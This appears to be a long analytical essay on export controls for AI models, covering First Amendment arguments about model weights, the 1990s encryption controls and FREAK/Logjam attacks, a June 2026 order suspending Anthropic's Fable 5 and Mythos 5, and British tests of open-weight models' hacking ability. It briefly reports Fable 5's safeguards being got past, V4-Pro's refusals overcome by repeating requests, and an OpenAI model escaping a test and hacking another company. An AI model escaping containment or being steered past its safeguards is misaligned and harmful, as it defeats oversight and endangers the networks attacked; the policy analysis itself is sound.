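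In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024), Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argues that Bernstein's case shows only that something can be code and still be speech. He also repeats an objection to *Junger* by another legal scholar, Orin Kerr. Kerr argues that the best way to explain a new padlock may be to hand it to someone and let them take it apart, but if that were enough to make an object speech, the First Amendment would cover everything.

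### Whether weights are speech

Whether model weights are protected speech became a more pressing question in June 2026, when the US government issued an export order on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. None of the three encryption cases answers it directly. People write source code, but a training algorithm sets a model's weights, and even an expert can learn almost nothing from reading them.

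Rozenshtein considers the difference between source code and model weights decisive. He compares the short source code of a toy model with its weights. Anyone who knows a little Python can follow the code, but the weights are just a list of numbers, and a real model has billions of them. To learn what they do, a researcher has to run the model or analyse it with other software. Because people distribute weights mainly so that computers can perform inference, he classes them with machine instructions. The closest comparison from the 1990s would be object code, whose status the panel in Bernstein's case did not decide.

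He considers the objection that weights resemble scientific data, such as raw seismograph output, which may be protected even though nobody can read it unaided. He answers that people use seismograph readings to describe the world, but use weights mainly to make a computer do something.

Rozenshtein allows for some exceptions. If someone publishes weights as a protest against AI regulation, he thinks a court should apply the O'Brien test. A restriction on weights might also violate users' rights if it kept them from using models at all, just as a ban on selling a video game could violate players' rights. In 2024 he thought a restriction was unlikely to have that effect because most people used hosted models. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, describes open-weight models as surging in popularity in the United States, which weakens that argument.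 Hosted models also don't meet the needs of researchers who have to examine the weights.

Michel Paradis, a lawyer who teaches at Columbia Law School, reaches the opposite conclusion about large language models in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024). He accepts that the government can often regulate the algorithms that run a model as instructions, but argues that the model's weights are data representing an enormous collection of speech whose contents people chose. He relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court said that presenting a curated collection of other people's speech is itself expressive, even when algorithms do some of the selecting.

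Paradis does not think it matters that people can't read weights. Nobody can read the marks on a CD either, and instrumental music is protected as speech even though it has no words. He adds that weights can carry a point of view, since a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer differently from one trained on MSNBC. He does not extend this argument to models that play Go or predict how proteins fold, which he would treat like other scientific data.

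The CD comparison is the weaker part of this argument. A CD player reproduces the song a musician recorded, while a language model can produce text that nobody chose and that contradicts its other answers. Paradis acknowledges the difference but finds no existing legal rule that makes it decisive. His point about selection is stronger. If the government ordered developers to remove certain political writings from their training data, it would interfere with an editorial choice.

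But Paradis is too quick to conclude that "pure speech" receives strict scrutiny. Karn made the same argument, and Richey rejected it because the level of scrutiny depended on the government's reason for the restriction. If a government restricts a model because the model can break into computer networks, its reason is unrelated to any opinions in the model's output. Richey's decision does not bind other courts, but *Corley* and *Green* also relied on the distinction between expression and function. A court could therefore agree with Paradis that weights are speech and still apply intermediate scrutiny.

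Rozenshtein has the better argument about large commercial models, though a court might treat a small research model differently. Fletcher's opinion depended on evidence of how cryptographers used source code among themselves. A scientist who publishes a small model with a paper so colleagues can check the findings could offer similar evidence, but a company that releases weights so customers can build products would find this harder.

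Lawyers also disagree about whether the text that models produce is speech. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that it is, while Atkinson and colleagues argue that it generally is not, because a model has no intention to communicate. A court could protect a chatbot's answer without giving anyone a right to publish the model's weights.

On 28 October 2026, Vagle wrote that it was unclear whether weights are speech, which implies that no court had settled the question by then. He advises building First Amendment protections into any licensing system anyway. This is sensible because the safeguards would burden the government relatively little, while a defeat in court could void the whole system. The panel in Bernstein's case found the controls on source code unconstitutional but could not separate them neatly from the rest of the encryption rules. It declined to rewrite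 the regulations line by line and upheld an order that also covered related devices and technology.

### Which licensing rules could survive

A rule modeled on the 1990s licensing system would be the easiest to challenge in court. Developers would need permission before publishing weights, officials could refuse on vague national security grounds, and nobody could appeal to a court. The rule would be even easier to challenge if it also covered research papers and source code, because a developer could then rely on *Junger* without having to prove that weights are speech. Limiting the rule to exports would not help much, because publishing on the internet reaches Americans as well as foreigners, and the panel in Bernstein's case was concerned with his right to speak rather than foreigners' right to listen.

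A licence that depended on a model's opinions would probably fail too. In Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, Rozenshtein and two other legal scholars, Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield, defend safety laws but agree that courts should strike down a law forbidding AI systems to criticise the government. Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, sees a similar First Amendment problem in regulating the contents of the documents that developers use to set a model's values.

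Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein defended SB 1047, a California bill that the governor later vetoed. It would have required developers of the largest models to certify that a model lacked extremely hazardous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon that could kill many people, or to take precautions against misuse. They recognised that a developer probably could not take those precautions after publishing the weights, so the bill would have blocked some open releases. They considered this constitutional because the restriction depended on what a model could do. They compared it to a ban on outdoor fires during a drought, which is lawful even though it prevents protesters from burning effigies. But they thought the law could be unconstitutional if officials rejected certificates without reading them or deliberately set a standard that no developer could meet.

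Paradis would apply strict scrutiny even to a law like this, because it restricts the development and distribution of language models. He does not think that every such law would fail, however, and notes that some national security laws have survived strict scrutiny. A licensing rule would have the best chance under either view if it:

- applied only to finished weights, leaving papers and source code alone;
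- required a licence only for models that reached a published level of dangerous ability in a specified test;
- gave officials a short deadline and made them explain a refusal in writing;
- allowed prompt review by a court, where the government had to prove the danger.

The government could also try to use the national security exception, which it did not rely on in Bernstein's case. It would have to prove that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". The damage from published weights is irreparable in that nobody can recall them, but whether it is direct and immediate depends on what other people later do with the model. Evidence that a model can break into well-defended networks would help the government, though it might not be enough.

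Rules that do not stop publication are the least vulnerable to free-speech challenges. The government can punish people who use a model to commit crimes, or require companies that rent out computing hardware to check their customers. It could also license private transfers of weights to particular foreign buyers, because such transfers look more like sales of a product than contributions to public debate. These measures avoid most of the prior restraint problem, but they cannot keep a model from spreading once its developer has published it. Keeping the weights out of circulation requires stopping publication, which is where the government faces its greatest legal difficulty.

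## How the United States gave up most encryption export controls

The US government relaxed its encryption export controls in steps between 1996 and 2000, though no court had struck them down, and it kept some of them. At the start of 1996, American companies needed an arms licence for most exports of encryption software with keys longer than 40 bits. Four years later, they could sell software with keys of any length to almost any private customer abroad after a government review, and programmers could post encryption source code online if they emailed officials its location.

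### Key length and the cracking contests

For most of the 1990s, the rules depended on the length of the key. Since each added bit doubles the number of possible keys, a 56-bit key takes 65,536 (2^16) times as much work to break as a 40-bit key. A computer that could try every 40-bit key in an hour would need about seven and a half years to try every 56-bit key, though on average it would find the right key halfway through.

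The 40-bit limit dates from 1992. According to Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, the NSA and the Commerce Department agreed with RSA Data Security, a leading maker of cryptographic software, to quickly approve products that used two of its ciphers with keys of up to 40 bits. Diffie co-invented public-key cryptography, and he and Landau both worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer company that stood to gain from freer exports. The National Research Council looked for an analytical reason for choosing 40 bits, found none, and thought the figure was most likely a political compromise.

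In the summer of 1995, Damien Doligez of the French research institute INRIA broke a message encrypted with a 40-bit key. Someone had posted the message, an order to the software company Netscape under an invented name and address, as a challenge. Doligez took eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers. In January 1996, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also took eight days, but used a single $83,000 graphics computer that tried about 830,000 keys a second. At that speed, trying every 56-bit key would have taken about 2,700 years.

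The best-known 56-bit cipher was the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government had adopted in 1977 to protect its sensitive but unclassified information. RSA offered prizes for breaking it. According to O'Reilly, the publisher of the EFF's book on the subject, teams of up to 22,000 volunteers won the early contests by linking more than 50,000 processors over the internet, and their fastest win took 39 days.

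The EFF then built a machine that did nothing but search for DES keys. According to Rambus, a chip company, more than 37,000 search units worked at once, and an ordinary PC checked any key that looked promising. In July 1998, the machine found the key to a contest message in 56 hours, trying 88 billion keys a second. The EFF reported that it had taken less than a year and less than $250,000 to build. The EFF was a little lucky to find the key after trying only about a quarter of the possibilities, but a complete search would have taken only nine and a half days. At the same speed, trying every 40-bit key would take about 12 seconds. Six months later, the machine and a worldwide network of volunteers together broke another DES message in less than 23 hours, according to the EFF (1999).

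John Gilmore, who led the project, said that if a civil liberties group could build such a machine, practically anyone could. That was an exaggeration, but a foreign intelligence service or a large company certainly could have. Most of the money went into design, so a second machine would have cost much less.

### Clipper and key recovery

The government wanted strong encryption that it could still read. In 1993, it proposed replacing DES with an 80-bit cipher in a system called Clipper. Under an arrangement called key escrow, federal agencies would each hold part of a copy of every key, and officials with legal authority could combine the parts to read the user's messages. An 80-bit key takes about 17 million times as much work to break as DES's 56-bit key, but few people bought Clipper products. A foreign bank, for example, had little reason to want a product whose keys the US government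 held.

Officials next offered easier exports in return for access. In August 1995, they proposed relaxing the controls on software with keys of up to 64 bits if the keys were held in escrow.

In a 1996 report requested by Congress, a National Research Council committee concluded that the advantages of wider use of encryption outweighed the disadvantages and that companies should be able to export DES products easily. It also advised the government to raise the permitted strength as technology improved and, according to Tech Monitor, not to promote key escrow aggressively yet. Thirteen of the 16 committee members had received security clearances, so officials could not easily claim that the committee had not seen the secret evidence.

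The Clinton administration did not take the advice at first. The Bureau of Export Administration's rule *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) moved civilian encryption to the Commerce Department. It let exporters sell 56-bit products abroad for two years if they promised to develop or market "key recovery" products, which would allow officials with legal authority to read encrypted messages without the user's knowledge. Key recovery was largely a new name for key escrow, which by then had a bad reputation. Exporters also had to submit a business plan with milestones and renew their permission every six months.

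The 1996 rule also kept the industry from relying on one of its main arguments, that comparable products were available abroad. President Clinton exempted encryption from the Commerce Department's usual duty to consider foreign alternatives, saying that exports could harm national security even if such alternatives existed. He added that neither the public nor a court could examine the question without exposing classified information.

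Almost no one outside the government was happy with the bargain, according to Government Executive's *Keys to the Code* (1997). James Bidzos, the president of RSA, told the magazine, "We're going to be exporting jobs, not cryptography." In September 1998, two months after the EFF's machine broke DES, the administration relaxed the rules for 56-bit products before the two years were up, but by then customers around the world wanted 128-bit keys.

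### From Wassenaar to the January 2000 rule

American controls achieved less if other countries exported strong encryption freely. In December 1998, the administration persuaded the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 countries that coordinate their export controls, to stop controlling mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits. The change implied that members would control products with longer keys, which some had never done, so it was stricter than it sounded. The 64-bit limit was cautious. The EFF's machine would have needed more than six years to try every key of that length.

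The agreement let each country apply the list in its own way, and European support soon weakened. A report for the European Parliament described ECHELON, a network the United States and its English-speaking allies used to intercept commercial communications. Diffie and Landau write that European governments with very different encryption policies now agreed they needed protection from American intelligence.

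Members of Congress had been introducing bills to loosen the controls since 1996. The later versions were called SAFE (Security and Freedom through Encryption), and none had enough support to override a presidential veto. In 1999, a SAFE bill passed all five committees responsible for it and was headed for the House floor. On 16 September, Vice President Al Gore announced that the administration would make similar changes itself. This let the administration keep the power to change the rules again, which a new law would have limited.

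The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) took effect on 14 January 2000 and made three main changes:

- Companies could export products with keys of any length to foreign individuals and businesses after a technical review. They could ship a product 30 days after submitting a complete request unless the bureau told them otherwise.
- They could also sell "retail" products, meaning widely available ones that needed little support and that users could not easily alter, to foreign governments.
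- Anyone could publish source code without a review if the public could get it and the author did not charge a fee or royalty for commercial products based on it. The author only had to send the bureau a copy or the web address by the time of publication.

The bureau estimated that this last notification would take five minutes. It also said that posting code where anyone could download it would not count as knowingly exporting it to an embargoed country. Under this rule, Zimmermann would have needed to send only one email to release PGP. American companies could also share encryption technology with most of their foreign employees in the United States without a licence, which removed much of the burden of the deemed-export rule.

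### What the government kept

Companies still needed a licence to sell foreign governments encryption products that did not count as retail, including powerful network equipment. Internet and telephone companies also needed one to use such products in services designed for a government. Diffie and Landau point out that national communications systems were the main target of American interception, so these exceptions protected what the intelligence agencies cared about most. The government also kept its ban on exports to Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria.

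Many companies still had to submit products for review and report their sales twice a year, which the bureau thought would take four hours each time. According to FindLaw's *Problems Remain with New Rules Liberalizing Export of Software Products*, the definitions were so convoluted that businesses would have to leave the work to lawyers and export specialists.

Published encryption code also remained subject to the export regulations. The government let people export it under an exception but did not give it the exclusion that covers most other published information. That exclusion is a regulation, so the government can also narrow it for AI model weights, although doing so would raise the free-speech problems that Bernstein and Junger raised for code.

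In July 2000, after the European Union announced that it would drop its own internal controls, the United States stopped requiring licences for exports to EU members and several other countries. In June 2002, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2002), formerly the Bureau of Export Administration, allowed companies to export mass-market products with keys longer than 64 bits to most countries without a licence after a 30-day review. It kept the notification and reporting rules for other products. Authors of public source code had to notify the bureau until 2021, when it limited this duty to code that uses non-standard cryptography.

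### Why the policy changed

Companies argued that the controls were giving business to foreign competitors. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999), a survey from George Washington University, counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 in December 1997. At least 167 of the 805 used ciphers stronger than DES. The survey also found 512 foreign companies that made or distributed encryption products. An industry group, Americans for Computer Privacy, paid for part of the research, and two of the five authors worked for a company that sold encryption software.

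A count of products does not show how many people used them or how well they worked. The National Research Council had examined descriptions of foreign products from an earlier version of the same survey and found serious weaknesses. One British program accepted a single-character password as its key. The council added that American products were not necessarily better.

The success of the German company Brokat is stronger evidence that the controls helped foreign competitors. Hoffman and colleagues quote a government advisory committee's finding that Brokat had won half of the European internet banking market within about four years. It entered the market by offering German banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers.

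Nobody knew how much the controls cost American companies. One survey found $160 million in known losses for 1993, while a software industry group claimed $6 billion to $9 billion in revenue was at risk. The National Research Council could not determine the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100, though it thought a few hundred million dollars a year was a plausible minimum. Losses were hard to measure partly because a foreign customer who expected licensing trouble might never contact an American supplier, so nobody would record a lost sale.

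By 1999, when the policy changed, many more businesses had come to need encryption to take orders and payments online. Diffie and Landau consider the internet the most obvious cause of the change, but they also emphasise open-source software, which had no single seller for the government to pressure. If an open-source program was exported without encryption, foreigners could easily add it. The armed forces also wanted to buy ordinary commercial software, whose makers were unlikely to include strong encryption they could not export. The existence of foreign encryption products does not alone explain the change, because Congress had heard evidence about them since 1993.

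The lawsuits probably had the most influence on how the new rules treated source code. Bernstein had won his appeal four months before Gore's announcement, and the government risked a Supreme Court ruling against its power to license code at all. The SAFE bill best explains the timing of the wider reform. Gore was also running for president and wanted support from Silicon Valley, where the controls were unpopular.

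AI developers who oppose controls on weights can make the same argument about foreign competition. The encryption dispute suggests that a government may resist this argument for years, until important customers and legislators adopt it.

### What delay was worth to the government

Supporters of the controls pointed out that much of the world's intercepted traffic was still unencrypted, and the National Research Council agreed that the controls had helped keep it that way. American companies dominated the software market, and few foreign companies built encryption into ordinary programs. People are more likely to use built-in encryption than a separate encryption tool. The council observed that two copies of a good encryption program abroad posed no plausible threat to national security, but that 20 million copies might.

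Even weak encryption could interfere with intelligence work if enough people used it. Interception equipment has a fraction of a second to either record a message or let it pass. An agency that can break one 40-bit key in a few days cannot do so for every message that passes through a satellite. The controls were less useful against major powers, which designed their own ciphers.

Police, by contrast, usually wanted to read the messages of particular suspects. Ed Appel, a National Security Council official, warned in 1997 that if unbreakable encryption was everywhere, "it becomes impossible for law enforcement to function". Diffie and Landau reply that, at least against terrorists, records of who contacted whom seem more useful than the contents of messages. They cite al-Qaeda members whom investigators caught through their use of anonymous mobile phones. Their argument counters Appel's most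 sweeping claim, but contact records do not help when a message is the only evidence of a crime.

The intelligence agencies could not publish their best evidence, so outsiders cannot judge how useful the delay was. The committee members with security clearances still favoured relaxing the controls, though not abolishing them. The NSA's priorities were changing too. In *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015), Landau describes how the agency began helping to protect private American communications in the mid-1990s, even though its targets could use the same protection. In 2001, the Department of Commerce still maintained that encryption controls could be "very effective", because a small group of companies supplied much of the world's cryptography.

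### FREAK and Logjam

The controls also weakened encryption inside the United States. Netscape offered its browser as a free download, and because foreigners could download it too, that version had only export-strength encryption. Americans could buy a boxed version with stronger encryption, but far more of them used the download. Many companies made one product with weak encryption for everyone to avoid the cost of maintaining two.

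Some of this weak encryption was still in use 15 years after the January 2000 rule. A browser and a secure website begin by agreeing on a cipher and exchanging a key for it. In the 1990s, products that used public-key cryptography for this exchange qualified for easy export only if their public keys were no longer than 512 bits. (This is weak because public-key systems need much longer keys than ciphers such as DES.) Websites supported these "export-grade" methods so that foreign customers could connect, and many never turned them off.

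In March 2015, researchers announced an attack called FREAK that took advantage of this. An attacker who controlled part of the connection, such as the Wi-Fi in a café, could proceed as follows:

1. The attacker alters the browser's opening message so that it asks the website for export-grade encryption.
2. The website replies with a 512-bit public key.
3. Because of a programming error, the browser accepts the weak key although it did not ask for one.
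4. The attacker works out the matching private key and can then read or change what passes between them.

The fourth step took several hours and cost about $100 in rented computing. Many websites kept the same weak key for long periods, so the attacker could do this work in advance. University of Michigan researchers scanned the internet and found that 36.7% of secure web servers with browser-trusted certificates were vulnerable when the attack became public.

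Two months later, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues described a related attack, Logjam, in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2015). It exploited a flaw in the rules browsers and servers followed to set up a connection, so even a browser without programming errors could be vulnerable. The attack worked against 8.4% of the million most popular web domains. Most of the vulnerable servers used the same 512-bit prime for the key exchange. After a week of calculation on that prime, the researchers could break an individual connection in about a minute.

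Browser makers responded with updates that rejected the weak keys. The US government had lifted the export limits with a single rule, but it could not remove the old ciphers from software already in use. The operators of each vulnerable server had to turn them off.

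## The June 2026 export order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The United States tried to apply export law to AI models twenty-five years after it relaxed its encryption controls. In January 2025, it issued a general rule on model weights, which it never enforced. In June 2026, it sent a letter to one company, Anthropic, which shut down its two most capable models worldwide within hours.

### The AI Diffusion Rule and published weights

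The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required an export licence for the weights of certain advanced closed models. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the rule applied at first to models trained with at least 10^26 computational operations. It also covered some weights that foreign companies produced on chips made with American technology. Companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could use an exception to send weights to any country not under an arms embargo.

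The rule did not cover published weights. It also left out any closed model whose training took fewer operations than that of the most advanced published model, as the law firm ArentFox Schiff explains in *The Parting Blow*. For example, a company that needed a licence to export a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would no longer need one if someone else published a model trained with 3 × 10^26. BIS was in effect accepting that there is little point in guarding a model when foreigners can download one trained with more operations. But the amount of training is only a rough guide to ability, and a newer model may be more capable even if it took fewer operations to train.

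On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements began to apply, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to replace it. A year later, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the department had not taken the steps needed to repeal it. The rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations, though lawyers often describe it as rescinded. The law firm Pillsbury therefore advised exporters to keep checking whether the rule covered their transactions, since the government has five years to bring a case.

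Even without the rule's own exemption, most open-weight models would be exempt from export controls under the published exclusion. The current text of eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* exempts unclassified technology and software that the public can get "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Once a developer posts weights on a public website where anyone can download them and pass them on, the weights are no longer subject to the export regulations. A model whose licence forbids users to share it might not qualify.

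The government could narrow this exclusion for weights, as it did for encryption code and, more recently, for some technology used to make firearms. That would not retrieve copies already made.

### How a ban on foreign users became a worldwide shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive security work.

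Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, then got Fable 5 to do some security work that its safeguards were supposed to block. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the government about this, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused.

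At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday, 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report, describes its terms. Until further notice, Anthropic needed a licence to export either model to any country or give any foreign national access to it, even inside the United States. It faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

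The order did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans in the United States, but it took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Blocking everyone outside the country would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners inside it, such as a French student in Ohio. Many people also used the models through other companies' software. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that a business could break the rules if its internal tools automatically sent a foreign employee's request to either model. Late that evening, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone and left its older ones running. Reddie suggests that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose.

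### The dispute and the settlement

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, that it had seen only a narrow weakness that exposed a few minor, previously known software flaws. It argued that no developer can make a model's safeguards perfect and that applying this standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. It also said the government had given its evidence only verbally.

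Anthropic later tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several less capable models found the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese family of open-weight models. Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit one of the flaws, and every model tested could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but its claim is specific enough for anyone with Amazon's report to check. In a letter of 18 June, the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of the House of Representatives had already asked Lutnick whether unrestricted models, including open-weight ones, had the capability that worried him.

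Sacks described the weakness as much more serious. He said it made a "cyber weapon" operable and that the government had used export controls reluctantly, because Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. The administration feared that the armed forces or intelligence agencies of China, Russia and other countries might misuse advanced models. Without Amazon's report, outsiders cannot tell which side described the danger correctly.

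The government's other disputes with Anthropic made its motives harder to judge. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" after Anthropic refused to let it use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) cites reports that the government planned no similar controls on other models with comparable hacking skills. But the government did ask OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to approved partners, and OpenAI agreed.

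Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on Monday, 15 June, and talks continued daily. On 26 June, Lutnick let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, almost three weeks after the shutdown.

Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists what Anthropic agreed to do in return:

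- look for security risks and deal with them;
- work with the government on protocols for these models and future ones;
- report malicious activity to the government.

Lutnick kept the power to restore the controls if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, and said it blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocked harmless programming requests more often than before.

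### Whether access is an export

Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS tell a single company that it now needs a licence. These letters take effect without public consultation, and BIS had used them before to stop sales of advanced chips to China. The June 2026 Harvard Law Review blog essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds his choice of regulation odd, because the regulation concerns military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but the order covered people from every foreign country. Lutnick also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

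The essay's main question is whether Anthropic exports anything when a foreigner sends a prompt and receives an answer. The model's weights never leave Anthropic's servers. For foreigners inside the United States, the government had to rely on the deemed-export rule, which applies only if a company "releases" technology or source code to them. The essay argues that using a hosted model is not a release, because the user never sees the model's weights, design or source code. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

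The government could reply that foreign laboratories can copy a hosted model's abilities through distillation, as Anthropic itself has often warned. The essay compares this to object code, which the regulations exclude from deemed exports even though engineers can sometimes work backwards from it to source code. This is a good answer on the law as written, but it does not address the government's practical concern that a spy could use the model to break into a network without needing to copy it.

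Rozenshtein also considers whether the government might treat the model's output or its weights as the export. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, so output such as instructions for using controlled hacking software might count. The Harvard essay replies that Lutnick's order named the models themselves and did not identify any such output. The weights fit export law best, but controlling them would affect only employees with access to them and might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the fault.

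Rozenshtein also notes that the House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of American technology. The bill's supporters evidently doubted that existing law went that far. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, by the export lawyer Loveless, presents the government's argument that export controls have always covered intangible technology and that advanced AI is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. That is a strong reason to think the government may control a model, but it does not show that using the model to answer a foreigner's question counts as exporting it.

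The Harvard essay suggests that the published exclusion might have protected Anthropic. This seems doubtful, because the public could use Fable 5 but could not obtain a copy to pass on. On 23 June, the company Legion Legaltech sued the government, arguing among other things that access is not a release. The government lifted the controls a week later.

### The same order for a published model

Whatever its legal basis, the order worked technically because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ran only on servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners controlled. Anthropic could switch the models off in an evening, or add the new classifier, without any action by users.

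If Anthropic had instead published the weights on 9 June, people in many countries would have had copies by the time Lutnick's letter arrived three days later. The regulations he was using exclude published material, so he would have had to change that exclusion before applying them to the weights. Anthropic could still have closed its own service, but that would not have affected the copies.

The settlement would have achieved much less too. Anthropic could not have promised to report malicious use that it had no way of seeing. It could have published the new classifier, but an attacker would have run the model without it. Some American companies might have deleted their copies to comply with the order, leaving defenders without the model, while the attackers the order targeted, such as foreign intelligence services, would have kept theirs.

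To keep weights out of circulation, the government would have to send its letter before the developer published them. The developer could then object that the order was a prior restraint. Lutnick's letter would be a poor model, since he gave no reasons and set no end date. The House members had to ask him what criteria he would use to lift the order and who would decide.

Even the successful shutdown may have removed less capability than it appeared to. If Anthropic's tests were right, an attacker who lost access to Fable 5 on 12 June could have downloaded Kimi K2.7 and found the same flaws. The order did keep attackers from using any other capabilities that a more serious way around Fable 5's safeguards might have exposed.

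### Harm to defenders and the case for a shutdown power

The shutdown hurt defenders most directly through the loss of Mythos 5, which organisations were using to look for weaknesses and fix them. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the loss weakened the cyber capabilities of American allies. Allies also had to wait longer than American organisations to regain access, because the first group to get it back was based in the United States. On 14 June, AI Village, a group of security researchers, joined an open letter asking the government to reconsider and return to a more transparent process. Nobody seems to have measured how many software flaws went unrepaired during the shutdown, so the size of the harm is unknown.

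Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue more broadly against the order in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*. They say foreign governments and businesses learned from it not to depend on American models, and that it pushed them towards open-weight ones, mostly Chinese. The Chinese company Z.ai released its open-weight GLM-5.2 the day after the order, and a Japanese laboratory advertised a model "without the risk of export controls". Some European lawmakers called for the European Union to secure its own AI.

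Graylin and Rosenwasser say these releases were responses to the order. That can be true only of the timing and marketing of GLM-5.2, since a large model can't be trained that quickly. Chinese open-weight models were gaining users long before June. But Graylin and Rosenwasser are right about incentives. A government can shut down a model only while people rely on hosted ones, and each shutdown gives customers a reason to switch to a model that nobody can take away.

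They are less convincing when they say that a ban on foreign nationals locks most engineers at American AI companies out of their own models. They rely on the share of technical staff born abroad, which is up to 70% at the leading companies, but many of those people may be American citizens or permanent residents, whom the order did not cover.

Governments still have a good reason to want a shutdown power. If a weakness in a model let anyone attack banks or power stations, waiting months for a new regulation would be dangerous, and a company that earns money from the model may be slow to withdraw it. Anthropic itself said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a process set out in law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Days before the order, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed that outside experts assess the risk first and that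 the law guard against political favouritism.

Congressman Ted Lieu signed the House letter questioning the order, but in July he and Nathaniel Moran introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act". DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports that they did so after an OpenAI model escaped from a test and hacked another company. A legislator can want the government to have this power and still object to how Lutnick used it. For hosted models, such a law could let officials act first and have a court review the decision within days, but for open-weight models the review would have to come before release.

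## GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3: how soon open models match closed ones

Anthropic tested Kimi K2.7 only on the flaws described in Amazon's report, so the results are limited evidence of how well open-weight models hack in general. British and American government testers studied that broader question in 2026.

Testers usually measure the capability lag by finding the closed model that did about as well as a new open-weight model and counting the months between the two releases.

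### The British study of GLM-5.2

In July 2026, AISI published results for two Chinese open-weight models: GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. AISI gave them 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. Eighteen tasks needed only a general technical background, while the eight hardest were meant for people with at least ten years' experience in security. The models had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

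At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest closed models four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also tested whether the models could carry out a whole attack on The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps in sequence, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

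GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. It got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models at hacking even when it was new.

AISI based its estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag on these results. Its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had found a lag of six to ten months. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer simulated networks to test on. It also cannot tell whether a model stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it could not sustain a long plan.

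In *Import AI 465*, Anthropic co-founder Clark favours the general explanation that open-weight models can look strong but are sometimes worse at applying what they have learned to new situations.

AISI says its figures probably underestimate the open models slightly, because it did not adapt its test set-up to get the most out of them. Safeguards hardly affected the results. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI overcame this by repeating the request a few times.

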